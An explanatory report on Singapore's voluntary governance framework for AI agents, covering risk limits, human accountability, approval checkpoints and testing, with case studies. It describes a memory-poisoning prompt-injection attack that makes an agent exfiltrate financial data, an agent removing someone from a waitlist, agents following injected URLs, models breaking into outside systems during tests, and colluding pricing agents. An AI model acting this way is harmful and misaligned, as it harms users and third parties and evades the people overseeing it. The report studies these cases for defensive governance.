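# Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI

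## What the framework is and where it came from

Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI is voluntary guidance for organisations that use AI agents, meaning AI systems that plan and take actions as well as produce text. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, wrote it. Josephine Teo, the Minister for Digital Development and Information, announced it at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 22 January 2026. Her ministry's launch statement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026), explained that agents needed their own guidance because they may have access to sensitive data and can change things, for example by updating a customer database or making a payment.

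The framework is intended for deployers, the organisations that use an agent, whether they built it or bought it. IMDA treats the text as a living document. It released version 1.5 of the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) on 20 May 2026 and a further update on 5 June. Version 1.5 keeps the structure of the January text and adds much more detail.

### What an agent is

IMDA acknowledges that there is no consensus on the definition of an agent. It works from features that most agents share, which are that they plan, decide and act with some independence, over several steps, towards a goal that a user has set. The framework covers only agents that run on generative AI models, usually large language models, though software agents that follow fixed rules have existed for much longer.

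Suppose a person asks an agent to book a gym class. The model interprets the request and works out what to do next. Instructions in ordinary language define the agent's role and limits. Its memory might hold the person's usual gym and earlier bookings. A simple chatbot can have all three. Planning and reasoning break the request into steps, such as checking the calendar, finding a class with room and reserving a place. Tools let the agent carry out those steps by reading the calendar and writing to the gym's booking system. Protocols are the standard formats for exchanging messages with tools or other agents.

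The last two of IMDA's eight components are for safety. Controls limit what the agent can reach and do. They include access restrictions, guardrails that check its behaviour before, during or after an action, and requirements for human approval. Logging and monitoring record what it did. Together, these components determine the agent's action-space (the range of actions open to it) and its autonomy (how far it decides for itself how to reach the goal).

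*Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety* (Chee, 2026) reports a real Australian case like the gym class example. An agent with the same task found a weakness in the booking system and removed someone else from the waitlist. A chatbot's bad answer does little until a person acts on it, but this agent harmed a stranger directly.

### Types of harm

IMDA lists five kinds of harm that can follow when an agent malfunctions:

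- Erroneous actions, such as booking a medical appointment on the wrong date or producing flawed code.
- Unauthorised actions, which fall outside the agent's permitted scope, such as going ahead without an approval that company policy requires.
- Biased or unfair actions, for instance in hiring, choosing vendors or paying out grants.
- Data breaches, where an attacker exploits the agent or the agent fails to recognise that data is sensitive. IMDA counts wrongful changes to data here as well as leaks.
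- Disruption to connected systems, such as deleting a production codebase or flooding an outside service with requests.

The categories overlap. An agent that deletes a codebase without permission has arguably caused three of these harms at once, so the list works better as a checklist than as a classification. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) points out that the list also differs from the EU AI Act's scheme, which runs from minimal to unacceptable risk. A deployer in Singapore has to judge for itself how likely each harm is and how bad it would be, because there are no tiers to look up.

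Most of the causes are familiar. Agents have the vulnerabilities of ordinary software and the faults of language models, including hallucination and susceptibility to prompt injection (text planted in material the agent reads, which makes it follow an attacker's instructions). But a fault can spread further in an agentic system. In IMDA's supply-chain example, a hallucinated inventory figure at one step leads to orders for far too much or too little stock at later steps.

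Several agents working together make this worse, and version 1.5 covers the problem in much more detail than the previous version. An organisation may lose track of how many agents it has, which IMDA calls agent sprawl. Agents may interpret the same request differently or work against each other, as when a customer support agent offers refunds to close complaints quickly while a revenue protection agent blocks them. Pricing agents at rival firms might watch each other's prices and settle on higher ones without being told to collude. Researchers have already studied collusion among pricing algorithms, but work on agents that run on language models is still under way, and IMDA leaves open how far multi-agent systems create new kinds of risk. Stephenson Harwood's *Launch of New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a law firm summary of version 1.0, already mentions escalating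 errors and unpredictable outcomes among interacting agents.

### The earlier Singapore frameworks

Singapore also released its first Model AI Governance Framework at Davos, on 23 January 2019, and the second edition there on 21 January 2020. The Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC), a role that IMDA holds by law, published both editions. PDPC's *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2020) covers four areas: internal governance, the level of human involvement in decisions, operations management, and communication with stakeholders.

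IMDA and its subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, then drafted a separate framework for generative AI, which they released for international comment on 16 January 2024. The AI Verify Foundation's *Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI* (2024) has nine dimensions, including labelling content by origin, research on safety and alignment, and AI for the public good. Much of that is more than a single company that wants to use a model can do. The agentic framework again addresses individual organisations, and IMDA identifies the 2020 edition as its foundation.

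The agentic framework inherits several features from the 2020 Model AI Governance Framework, which was also a voluntary, "living" document illustrated with examples from industry. The 2020 framework already advised organisations to consider how severe and how reversible a harm would be, and whether human review was feasible, when deciding how closely people should supervise a system.

The two frameworks differ because the systems they cover do different things. PDPC wrote the 2020 framework with AI in mind that makes or supports decisions about a person, such as diagnosing an illness, assessing a loan application or recommending a product. It excluded off-the-shelf software that had gained AI features, and it did not address catastrophic failure from cyber-attacks. The 2026 framework expressly covers agents from outside vendors. It also addresses security throughout, because an attacker who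 takes over an agent gains its access to files and accounts.

### Sources on agents

For the parts on agents, IMDA drew heavily on work that other bodies had only just published. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore (CSA) released a draft addendum to its AI security guidelines on 22 October 2025 and took comments until the end of the year (CSA, 2025). IMDA took from the draft a way of assessing risk by mapping an agent's workflow and tracing where untrusted data could enter and spread. CSA published the final text, *Securing Agentic AI* (2026), on 17 June 2026, twelve days after IMDA's latest update, version 1.5, which therefore still refers readers to the draft.

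GovTech, the government's technology agency, released the Agentic Risk and Capability Framework in December 2025. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) traces every risk to one of three sources: a component of the agent, the design of the wider system, or a capability, which is something the agent can do by itself, such as running code or making a payment. Each entry in an organisation's risk register combines a source, a way of failing and the resulting hazard. In one example entry, a malicious website compromises an agent with internet access through prompt injection. Khoo, Foo and Lee prefer to analyse capabilities rather than individual tools because many tools do the same job and a single tool can do many jobs, so rules for each tool would quickly go out of date. IMDA adapted its diagram of an agent's components partly from this work.

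The framework's distinction between action-space and autonomy comes from *AI Agents in Action*, which the World Economic Forum wrote with the consultancy Capgemini and published on 27 November 2025. In an article on the same subject, the World Economic Forum (2025) compared a robot vacuum cleaner with a personal digital assistant. The vacuum cleaner has a fair amount of autonomy but almost no authority, and it works in a simple environment. The assistant may access sensitive data on several platforms and act in its user's name, so it needs much more scrutiny.

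### Was it the first?

These dates bear on the claim, made since the framework's launch, that it was a world first. MDDI called it "first in the world to include a comprehensive guide for enterprises" on deploying agents responsibly. Others left out the qualifier about a comprehensive guide. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026) presents it as the world's first governance framework designed specifically for autonomous agents, and Computer Weekly's *Singapore debuts world's first governance framework for agentic AI* (2026) makes a similar claim in its headline.

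Singapore's framework was not the first guidance on AI agents. The CSA draft, GovTech's framework and a World Economic Forum report all appeared in the three months before its launch, and the first two came from Singapore's public sector. Khoo and colleagues also survey other earlier guidance, including a white paper on agent threats from the security group OWASP and advice from OpenAI on limiting the actions an agent can take.

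MDDI's own wording is easier to defend. CSA's addendum deals with security, and GovTech's framework is a technical method for finding risks and matching controls to them. Khoo and colleagues judged most earlier work too narrow or too general for organisations to put into practice. The World Economic Forum report is the hardest to distinguish from MDDI's framework, since it also addresses organisations adopting agents and combines evaluation with governance. MDDI did not limit its claim to governments, so the claim depends largely on what "comprehensive" means.

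### The four dimensions, applied to OpenClaw

IMDA arranges its advice under four headings, which it calls dimensions.

1. Assess and bound the risks upfront: choose suitable tasks for agents, and limit their tools, data and permissions before they start work.
2. Make humans meaningfully accountable: divide responsibilities clearly inside and outside the organisation, and set checkpoints at which a person must approve an action, while guarding against automation bias, the tendency to over-trust a system that has worked well before.
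3. Implement technical controls and processes: build in safeguards during development, test before deployment, then release the agent gradually and keep monitoring it.
4. Enable end-user responsibility: tell users what the agent can do and what data it can reach, and train them to supervise it without losing their own skills.

An organisation should go back to the earlier steps when monitoring turns up a problem.

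IMDA's *Responsible Deployment of OpenClaw*, a case study dated 14 May 2026, is the fullest demonstration of the framework. OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant operated through chat applications such as WhatsApp and Slack. It began as a hobby project and became popular very quickly after its release in November 2025. By default it has the same privileges as the user account that installed it, so it can open any file that the user can. In a shared Slack channel it may take instructions from anyone present. By late April 2026 a public database listed more than 400 vulnerabilities related to it, over 100 of them rated high and more than 10 critical. A security firm also found 341 malicious add-on "skills" in public marketplaces on 1 February and 824 by the middle of the month.

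One of IMDA's examples shows why a single safeguard would not be enough. An attacker plants two instructions in OpenClaw's long-term memory, perhaps through emails or web pages that it reads. The first is to gather all relevant data in one place when preparing financial reports, and the second is to export any such collection to an external backup. Each looks reasonable on its own. When someone asks for a financial report weeks later, OpenClaw follows both and sends the data outside the company.

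IMDA's recommendations would address this attack at several points. Under the first dimension, a company would apply least privilege, which means giving each agent only the access its task needs. It would keep OpenClaw away from sensitive systems and run several narrow agents instead of one with access to everything. Under the second, a person would have to approve high-stakes steps, and a system-level control (a limit enforced by software outside the model) would prevent the agent from taking them until then. IMDA warns against relying on a prompt-layer control, an instruction to the model to ask first, because the model may "forget" it or an attacker may bypass it. The third dimension adds a proxy that screens all outgoing traffic and that the agent cannot alter. It also calls for tests in which staff deliberately attempt forbidden actions, and for rebuilding the system from a clean copy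 after a compromise, since poisoned memory survives a restart. Training under the fourth dimension makes staff more likely to keep the agent within these limits.

The advice is practical because it draws on the experience of GovTech, CSA and companies such as Grab and Microsoft that had experimented with OpenClaw, but the case study includes no figures on how much the measures reduce incidents. IMDA acknowledges that standards for giving agents finely graded permissions are still in development, and that a personal assistant is useful largely because it has broad access. Some risk therefore remains even with safeguards, and IMDA says accepting it should be a deliberate choice, not a result of default settings.

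The case study covers the fourth dimension least, with a single recommendation on training and usage guidance. This dimension also fits private users poorly, because a person who installs OpenClaw at home is both deployer and end-user. Two weeks later, CSA's *Advisory on Cybersecurity Risks of OpenClaw* (2026) partly fixed this by splitting its advice into a short list for individuals and a longer, stricter one for organisations.

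### What version 1.5 changed

A summary of the OpenClaw case study went into version 1.5 six days after its release. IMDA attributes the revision to feedback from more than 60 companies. The most visible result is more than a dozen case studies from organisations including the bank OCBC, Tencent, Google and Workday. The definition of an agent now includes controls and logging as core components. When assessing risk, deployers should now also weigh the complexity of the whole system and their dependence on outside providers.

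IMDA also added guidance on daily operation. It now separates companies that provide agent platforms from those that build applications on them, which matters when they dispute who is responsible for a failure. It suggests tracking how often human reviewers overrule an agent and how quickly they respond, as signs of whether they are still paying attention. It compares types of control and recommends a formal process for managing changes, since a small change can have large effects in a complex system. It also warns that a business may struggle to keep running if its staff lose the skills needed for work that agents have taken over.

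Testing was the main work left unfinished at the launch, when MDDI said that IMDA was developing guidelines for it. The guidelines were released on 14 October 2026 as a starter kit, which Chee describes as a way to check both whether an agent reached the right outcome and how it got there, including which tools it used and whether it kept to its permissions. A week earlier, Senior Minister of State Tan Kiat How had said that the government was reviewing and strengthening its frameworks to account for increasingly autonomous agents, according to CNA's *Singapore government running trials to understand how to implement AI agents responsibly* (2026).

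## Limiting what an agent can do

Under the framework's first dimension, a deployer sets limits on an agent before it starts work. In IMDA's terms, the deployer can limit the agent's action-space, which is what it can do, and its autonomy, which is how much it decides for itself about how to do it. The action-space, which includes any transactions the agent can execute, depends on which tools the agent may use and what it is permitted to do with them. Autonomy depends on the agent's instructions and on how closely people are involved.

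An agent confined to a sandbox, an isolated environment from which it cannot affect other systems, has a small action-space. Access to the organisation's internal systems or to outside services makes the action-space larger, and permission to change data expands it more than read-only permission does. A computer-use agent, which clicks and types in a browser as a person would, has a very large action-space because it does not need a purpose-built tool for each job. An agent has more autonomy when it uses its own judgement than when it must follow a detailed procedure.

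IMDA uses four versions of a software-engineering agent to show that the two properties can vary independently.

| | Less autonomy | More autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| **Smaller action-space** | Lists the files in a directory but needs approval to read any of them; cannot write to files or use the web | Searches and reads any file to diagnose a problem; cannot write to files or reach outside systems |
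| **Larger action-space** | Browses the web and reads and modifies files, but only with approval at each step or under a fixed procedure | Browses the web, writes code, runs tests and deploys features and fixes on its own |

In the top row, both agents can read files but not change them, and only the second chooses which files to open. The bottom row is a less exact comparison because the fourth agent can also deploy code. Still, the agent at the bottom left could do far more damage than the one at the top right, although it has less freedom to choose its steps.

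Removing an agent's write access limits the damage each mistake can do, while having it follow a fixed procedure makes mistakes rarer. The mistakes that still happen under a fixed procedure can be as bad as the agent's tools allow.

### Judging the risk

IMDA treats risk as a function of likelihood and impact, and lists factors that raise each. Impact is higher when the work tolerates less error, so an agent that executes financial transactions can do more harm than one that summarises internal meetings. Access to sensitive data also raises the impact, especially if the agent's memory carries that data from one session to the next. Write access, a wide choice of actions and connections to outside systems raise it too, and the agent could overload those systems or leak data to them. Impact is also higher when actions are hard to reverse. An agent can easily reschedule a meeting, but it cannot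 take back an email to a customer or easily undo the obligations a contract creates.

Several factors make harm more likely. Greater autonomy and more complex tasks make an agent less predictable. Exposure to the web, or to other systems that outsiders maintain, gives attackers more chances to use prompt injection. An agent from an outside vendor may be harder to observe and control. Systems in which several agents make decisions and hand work to each other can behave in unexpected ways.

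IMDA sets no weights or thresholds for these factors. It recommends also using threat modelling to identify the specific ways an attacker could compromise the system. In its summary of CSA's final guidance on securing agents, the law firm Rajah & Tann Asia (2026) lists likelihood, impact, available resources and risk appetite as grounds for deciding which risks to address first. Two organisations with the same agent could therefore reasonably set different limits. IMDA also points out that some tasks do not suit agents and that ordinary rule-based software may do them better.

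### Sorting IT tickets at Dayos

Dayos, a Singapore-based enterprise automation company, built its own risk scale when it replaced its ServiceNow ticketing software with an AI agent. The replacement took 45 days and cut licence costs by $121,000 a year. Before launch, Dayos scored every type of IT ticket on how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo the action, and whether a person could realistically review each step. It then used the scores to sort the ticket types into three tiers.

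- **Tier 1 (60% of tickets)** covers password resets, access requests and status inquiries. The agent proposes a solution, the user confirms it or objects, and the agent adjusts until the ticket closes. No engineer takes part, but a reviewer checks a sample of the agent's recorded reasoning in biweekly audits.
- **Tier 2 (30%)** includes updates to the chart of accounts and failed connections between systems. The agent investigates and proposes a fix, which an engineer must approve before anything happens.
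- **Tier 3 (10%)** covers production deployments, security changes and permission modifications. The agent does not touch these.

Most of this sorting is sensible, but at least some access requests belong in a higher tier. Dayos counts every Tier 1 action as fully reversible. An administrator can withdraw access that the agent granted by mistake, but the employee may already have read a salary file. The Tier 1 safeguards are also weak against this error, because the user who confirms the agent's proposal is the person who wanted the access, and the audits come afterwards and cover only a sample. Dayos does not let the agent modify permissions at all, but does not explain how permission modifications differ from access requests. It could sort access requests by what they open, letting the agent grant access to a shared calendar but requiring approval for payroll records.

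The tiers also depend on the agent's own judgment of how urgent and complex each ticket is. If the agent mistakes a security change for a routine request, the tiers would protect the company only if the agent's permissions also prevented it from making security changes. Dayos does not specify whether they do.

### Enforcing limits outside the model

This kind of failure is why IMDA prefers system-level controls to prompt-layer controls for agents in general, including OpenClaw. If the software blocks the tool for changing security settings, the agent cannot use it, whatever the model outputs. Likewise, when steps must happen in a certain order, building that order into the workflow is more reliable than describing it in a prompt. System-level controls are also easier to keep consistent, because different users tend to write different prompts. They can restrict a tool without blocking it,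 for example by making it read-only or limiting how often the agent can call it.

Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company that provides privacy infrastructure, applies this approach to its own payroll agent. Each month the agent calculates salaries and contributions, checks expense claims and pays staff. Before each run, the human resources director issues a digital credential that specifies which employee records the agent can access, the contribution rates, the expense rules and the maximum total bank transfer, which is base salary plus a margin.

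Every action then goes through a trusted execution environment, a protected area of hardware that runs code isolated from the rest of the system. The environment checks the action against the credential, then blocks and logs anything outside the limits. Employee ID numbers, salary figures and bank details stay inside the environment, and the agent receives only reference codes and general reasons for any problem. If an attacker tricked the agent into requesting a transfer above the maximum, the environment would block it, and the agent could not reveal bank details because it never receives them.

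The design may miss errors within the limits, such as a false expense claim below the cap, and the limits themselves will be wrong if the figures in the credential are wrong. Payroll suits this approach unusually well because the company can state most of the limits as numbers in advance.

Other risks are harder to put into fixed rules. Harmful content takes many forms, so IMDA accepts that a model may be the most effective way to detect it. Cyber Sierra, a Singapore company whose agent answers security questionnaires, combines models with fixed rules. A language model checks whether the evidence supports each answer, other software scores the answer's relevance and faithfulness, and the system stops the agent if it fails to reach the required standard within three rounds. When the company found that outdated documents were causing mistakes, it chose a more deterministic solution and labelled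 its documents with details such as version and expiry date, so that the agent would receive only current ones.

Where a deployer has to rely on a less predictable control, IMDA recommends adding more monitoring or human review.

### Identity and permissions

Access controls work only if the system can identify which agent is acting and on whose authority. IMDA therefore recommends giving each agent its own identity, which other systems can verify cryptographically, and keeping all identities and permissions in a central system. The organisation should tie each identity to a human user, a department or a supervising agent, and record whether the agent is acting independently or on behalf of a particular person.

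Permissions should follow least privilege, expire after a set time or session, and not pass from one agent to another. Users should not be able to give an agent more authority than they hold themselves. If an employee cannot open the payroll database, an agent acting on that employee's authority should not be able to open it either. Otherwise staff could bypass their restrictions by asking an agent to fetch the data.

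IMDA calls this a rule of thumb, and it is hard to apply to an agent that also has permissions attached to its role. For example, a company-wide assistant might need access to every department's records while showing each user only those they are allowed to see.

IMDA acknowledges that current identity systems are not fully ready for agents. They typically grant a fixed set of permissions in advance, but an agent may need permissions that change with the task and the level of risk. They also tend to tie each login to one person, which is a problem when an agent serves several people with different permissions, as OpenClaw may in a shared Slack channel, or when it creates sub-agents to act for it. Companies are extending existing identity systems to agents, and new standards are in development. CSA's *AI Agents* (2026), which summarises a government trial with Google, also concludes that identity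 and permission systems designed around human users may need to change.

In the meantime, some organisations use simpler boundaries. By default, the pharmaceutical company MSD restricts an agent in a vendor's software to that vendor's own platform. The vendor may have tested the agent thoroughly there, but not for actions that cross into other systems.

### When an agent needs wide access

Least privilege is hardest to apply when an agent's usefulness depends on broad access to information. Stability Solutions, a blockchain infrastructure company based in the US and Singapore, runs 26 agents around the clock across almost all its functions. It designed the system, called L3, to access as much information as possible. When engineers plan an upgrade, L3 can alert them to marketing activities the upgrade might disrupt. The agents also write code, resolve network problems and act as personal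 assistants.

Least privilege allows an agent whatever access its task needs, so a broad enough task can justify almost any access. The principle offers little protection unless the company also asks whether the task has to be so broad. To warn about clashes between teams, L3 might need only the dates of their plans, not the documents behind them. Stability could also divide access among the 26 agents, since IMDA sees separate permissions for each agent as an advantage of using several. But IMDA presents Stability as an example of stricter controls on external agents and does not discuss whether the internal ones have too much access.

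The external agent, Howard, answers questions about L3 and the company. It has its own memory, built from information that L3's agents select, and employees screen messages from outsiders before Howard receives them. The separate memory is a strong control because Howard cannot reveal trade secrets that are not in it. However, this control relies on other agents to judge what Howard should know, and Stability expects the human screening to become unnecessary as Howard improves.

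An internal agent that talks only to staff may still read a malicious email or web page. If an attacker took over one of L3's agents this way, the company's policy of wide access would make the breach much worse.

### Testing before deployment

Deployers need to test whether their limits work. IMDA recommends checking whether an agent completes its task accurately, follows procedures, and asks for approval when it should. Testers should also check that it calls the right tools in the right order, with the right inputs and permissions, and see how it handles errors and unusual situations. They should repeat tests with small variations, because an agent may behave differently each time. When several agents work together, testers need to examine them individually and as a group.

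Judging an agent only by its final output can be misleading. Singapore's AI safety institute (Singapore AISI, 2026) points out that an agent can complete a task but mishandle sensitive information on the way, while an agent that fails the task may look safe simply because it leaks nothing. The institute therefore favours measuring capability and safety separately and examining everything the agent did.

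Reviewing all those steps takes a lot of work, so testers often use language models as judges. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes a joint exercise by AI safety institutes and other government bodies to examine how well this works. In the part Singapore led, they tested two models as agents and two others as judges, looking for fraud and data leaks in nine languages. People then assessed the results too, but they could see the judges' evaluations, which may have influenced their own. The organisers treated the exercise mainly as a study of testing methods because agent testing is still at an early stage.

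### The trial with Google

Google, CSA, GovTech and IMDA began a roughly four-month trial of computer-use agents for public services in August 2025. One use was checking government websites, where the agent found inactive pages, filler text and wrong addresses that testers had planted.

The agent was also used to test chatbots for safety. It entered test prompts with close to full accuracy across different languages and formats, according to Fintech News Singapore's *Singapore AI Agents Sandbox Reveals Efficiency Gains but Also Significant Risks*. Early on, though, the model's content filters blocked some of the harmful prompts the tests required. The agent also relied on screenshots and, IMDA reports, had difficulty reproducing longer replies accurately. This is a serious weakness in a safety tester, since an inaccurate record of a reply could hide a failure.

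The third use was helping people apply for social assistance. Testers gave the agent personal details that the application did not require, and in "a significant number of cases" it included some of them. In its logged reasoning, the agent sometimes considered the details relevant or assumed that it had to use everything. IMDA suggests that this finding could lead to more specific prompt-layer safeguards. If a deployer knows exactly what a form requires, removing the other details before the agent sees them would be more reliable.

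The testers also tried prompt injection, including through a malicious chatbot. The agent sometimes followed instructions to visit arbitrary web addresses. Restricting it to a list of permitted websites could prevent this. The published summaries give no failure rates, so they don't show how often these problems occur.

IMDA advises deployers to make test environments as realistic as possible without giving agents premature access to tools that affect the real world. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes tests in which a misconfigured internet connection let its models break into real outside systems, so testers also need to check what the test environment can connect to.

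### Testing data access at City Developments

City Developments, a Singapore property company, has an internal system of agents that retrieves business information for staff. Knovel Engineering, an AI consultancy, focused its test of the system on whether users could obtain only the information they had a right to see. This limit matters because a company-wide assistant may have wider access than the person using it.

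Knovel tested all 28 combinations of seven user accounts and four business domains. Testers used restricted accounts to ask increasingly indirect questions about domains those accounts could not access. For example, a user with access only to property data might ask about a hotel's fourth-quarter revenue. Knovel then compared the answers with those that authorised accounts received, which helps distinguish real leaks from invented figures. It also gave the system partly correct versions of its hidden instructions and tool calls to see whether it would correct them or fill in the gaps.

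IMDA's account describes Knovel's method but not the results. Singapore AISI's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* distinguishes between failing to recognise that information such as a password is sensitive, failing to consider who will receive it, and failing to follow a data policy. Knovel mainly tested whether the system considered the recipient, so an agent could pass and still put a password into a report for someone with access to that domain.

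### The October 2026 starter kit

IMDA's Starter Kit for Testing Agentic Systems for Safety and Reliability gives deployers a more general procedure. AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026) lists its four steps:

1. Identify the risks.
2. Design tests for them.
3. Analyse the test results and logs.
4. Monitor the agent continuously and retest it.

For an assistant like the one at City Developments, the main risk might be that users see other departments' data. Testers could try to get this data through restricted accounts, then check the logs to see which records the agent opened, even if its answers revealed none of the data. They would repeat the tests whenever the model or its permissions changed.

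Chee reports that IMDA developed the kit with government agencies and more than 20 companies that deploy or test agents, including Amazon, Microsoft and Singtel. It extends IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability*, which covers five risks and includes guidance on deciding what scores are good enough. For an agent, the score needed depends heavily on what the agent can do. A 1% error rate may be tolerable for setting meeting times but probably not for paying salaries. The framework sets no general pass mark, and IMDA leaves each organisation to decide whether it can accept the risk that remains after safeguards are in place.

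## Keeping humans accountable for what agents do

Once an organisation has accepted the remaining risk, someone must answer for what the agent does. This is the subject of the framework's second dimension, which involves three easily confused ideas: accountability (who answers for an outcome), oversight (who can see what an agent is doing and stop it), and legal liability (who must pay compensation or face a penalty).

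Suppose an agent pays a supplier twice. The finance director may have to explain the mistake to the board, even though a clerk was watching the agent, and a court may order the software vendor to cover part of the loss. IMDA's framework gives advice on accountability and oversight but does not allocate liability.

Jasmin Lau, Senior Minister of State for Digital Development and Information, told Parliament on 4 November 2026 that agents "can act for us, but they cannot answer for us". She was responding to MP Tin Pei Ling's proposal for a registry that would let others verify an agent's identity and mandate, according to AsiaOne's *'Who answers for AI agents?'* (2026). The government has not decided whether Singapore needs a national registry, but GovTech is developing an internal one so that agencies can track their agents and the officers responsible for them. This registry would show who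 is accountable for each agent, but that officer may still have no practical way to stop the agent in time.

Liability is less settled. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) describe a "legal attribution gap", in which technical credentials can show that an agent had permission to act but not who is legally responsible for it. They promote their own system for closing it, which would register each agent to an identified legal person. Courts have dealt with some simpler cases. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. In *Mobley v Workday* (2024), a US court allowed a claim to proceed that a vendor of AI screening software had acted as the employer's agent in the legal sense, so liability may reach vendors as well as deployers. Whether deployers should be strictly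 liable, meaning liable even without fault, is still unresolved.

### Why deployers answer for their agents

IMDA's argument has four steps:

1. The organisations that deploy agents, and the people who oversee them, remain accountable for what the agents do.
2. This is hard to put into practice, because an agent's actions do not follow fixed logic and several companies may have contributed to the system.
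3. Organisations should therefore assign duties clearly, both internally and with outside companies.
4. People should approve the actions that matter most, and the organisation should check that their approval still means something.

IMDA asserts the first step with little argument, but Wang (2026) argues for it in *Final Authority in AI Governance*. Wang reasons that a model's developer may understand the model best but does not know the deployer's contracts, local regulations or internal approval rules. The deployer does, and it also authorises the action and bears most of the consequences, so it should have the final say. Wang accepts that developers need strong authority over the release of the most capable models. Wang also compared public guidance from five jurisdictions and rated Singapore's "strongly downstream", meaning that authority lies mainly with the deployer. Wang promotes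 a method for approving and recording agents' actions.

The argument for holding the deployer accountable is weaker when the deployer cannot see the fault. A developer might update its model and change how an agent handles refunds, and the deployer might only find out from customer complaints. Holding the deployer accountable is reasonable if it could have demanded notice of updates, tested the new version or chosen not to use the agent. How the deployer divides duties with its suppliers therefore matters a great deal.

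### Dividing up the duties

The value chain IMDA describes starts with the developers of the underlying model. Platform providers offer the infrastructure for building agents, tooling providers supply connections to other software, and system providers or app developers turn these into a product. The deployer puts the product to use, and end users work with it. A company can have several roles. A bank that builds its own agent, for example, is both system provider and deployer.

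IMDA suggests that an organisation's senior leaders decide which uses to permit and what data agents can access. Product teams would design, test and monitor the agents. Cybersecurity teams would set minimum safeguards and look for weaknesses, partly by attacking the system themselves. Users would follow the organisation's policies, attend training and report problems.

PwC Singapore divides responsibility more specifically for an application that drafts sections of internal reports. Three agents, working mostly in sequence, retrieve source material and draft text from PwC's standard templates.

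- **The use case owner** confirms that the application meets a legitimate need, and remains accountable for its responsible use and for making sure that people oversee it.
- **The technology risk management team** advises on security, compliance and access rights.
- **The AI Factory**, the in-house development team, builds the application, monitors changes to the underlying models and manages updates.
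- **Subject specialists** check each draft for accuracy, completeness and method before anyone relies on it.

Suppose a report cites a regulation that no longer applies. The template may have been out of date or the agents may have retrieved the wrong document, and the specialist failed to notice. PwC's division of duties makes it easier to find which duty was not met, and one owner answers for the application as a whole. That owner also needs the power to withdraw the application or have the AI Factory fix it, but IMDA's account does not mention this power.

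A deployer that buys an agent has less control over it than one that builds its own. IMDA advises the buyer to settle in the contract who is responsible for security, data protection and performance, and to reconsider the deployment if gaps remain. Vendors may also not be clear about what information an agent draws on, what it infers from conversations and how it stores data. IMDA recommends asking for this information and for technical features such as narrowly limited access keys and logs of tool calls. If the vendor cannot provide these, the deployer can choose another product, build its own or keep the agent away from sensitive data.

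A large bank may be able to negotiate such terms, but a small firm will often have to accept the vendor's standard contract. Its realistic options are then to limit what the agent does or go without it. Even if a contract requires the vendor to pay for a failure, the deployer remains accountable for it under IMDA's approach.

### When a person must approve

IMDA distinguishes four levels of human involvement, citing work from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University.

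| Level | What the person does |
|---|---|
| Agent proposes, human operates | Reviews and approves every action |
| Agent and human collaborate | Approves significant steps, such as making a payment, and can pause the agent or take over at any time |
| Agent operates, human approves | Approves only critical steps or failures, such as a payment above a set amount |
| Agent operates, human observes | Approves nothing, but may audit the agent's actions afterwards |

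Approving every action gives the most control but saves little time, and at the lowest level of involvement a person may discover a mistake only after it has done harm. The two middle levels depend on well-chosen checkpoints. IMDA suggests requiring approval for four kinds of action:

- **High-stakes actions**, such as editing sensitive data, making a final decision in healthcare or law, or doing something that may create liability.
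- **Irreversible actions**, such as permanently deleting data, sending messages or making payments.
- **Atypical actions**, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median.
- **Actions that the user has chosen to approve**, such as purchases above a certain amount.

A system-level control can enforce a checkpoint on payments or deletions, because software can recognise them from the tool the agent calls. Atypical behaviour is harder to catch, because someone first has to define what is normal, and a harmful action may look ordinary.

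IMDA recommends that requests for human approval be short and clear, stating the risk without long logs. For complex work, the reviewer might edit the agent's plan before the agent starts. For high-risk actions, the organisation can require a written reason for approving or rejecting the request.

Tencent's engineers use an agent called CodeBuddy to plan, write, test and deploy code. Its default settings vary with the type of action.

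| Action | Default |
|---|---|
| Read files | No approval needed |
| Edit files | Approval lasts for one session |
| Run commands on the computer | Approval is permanent for that project or command |
| Request data from the web | Approval needed |
| Use outside tools | Rules allow the tool, block it or require approval, with an extra trust check for new connections |

Users and organisations can, for example, relax these settings for a prototype and tighten them for a project with access to live systems. CodeBuddy also explains complex commands in plain language, including any side effects.

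The defaults are oddly stricter about editing files than running commands. Permission to edit expires after a session, while permission to run a command can be permanent, even though a command can also delete files or send them elsewhere. Tencent's safeguard is a monitor that requires new approval when a command looks suspicious. In its example, an engineer has approved a command that fetches documentation, and a later version of the command also writes an unexpected file. This safeguard depends on the monitor detecting the change, whereas if the approval expired, the command would go back to the engineer whether or not the change was detected.

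### Automation bias

Checkpoints achieve little if people approve whatever an agent proposes. IMDA recognises that agents act too quickly for people to follow everything, that frequent requests cause alert fatigue, and that people come to trust a system that has worked well. A more reliable agent can make reviewers less careful, because they see fewer errors and have less reason to expect more. IMDA also accepts that continuous human oversight of every workflow is impractical at scale.

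The framework recommends auditing the people who review agents' actions. An organisation can track how long reviewers take to respond and how often they reject or change an agent's actions (the override rate). A low override rate or very quick responses may mean that reviewers are approving actions without thinking. The organisation can also look for reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from everyone else's.

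The override rate doesn't show how many errors reviewers miss. In a hypothetical example, two reviewers each check 1,000 actions and reject only actions that are wrong. The first catches 2 of the 10 errors in her batch, and the second catches the only 2 errors in his. Both have an override rate of 0.2%, even though the first reviewer missed 80% of the errors in her batch.

The rate means little unless the organisation knows how many errors there were to catch. It could plant, say, 20 faulty proposals that cannot take effect and count how many the reviewer rejects. It could also have a second person recheck a sample of approved actions. IMDA recommends regular audits of human oversight but does not list planted errors among its methods. Response times can also mislead, because a quick answer may come from an expert with an easy case.

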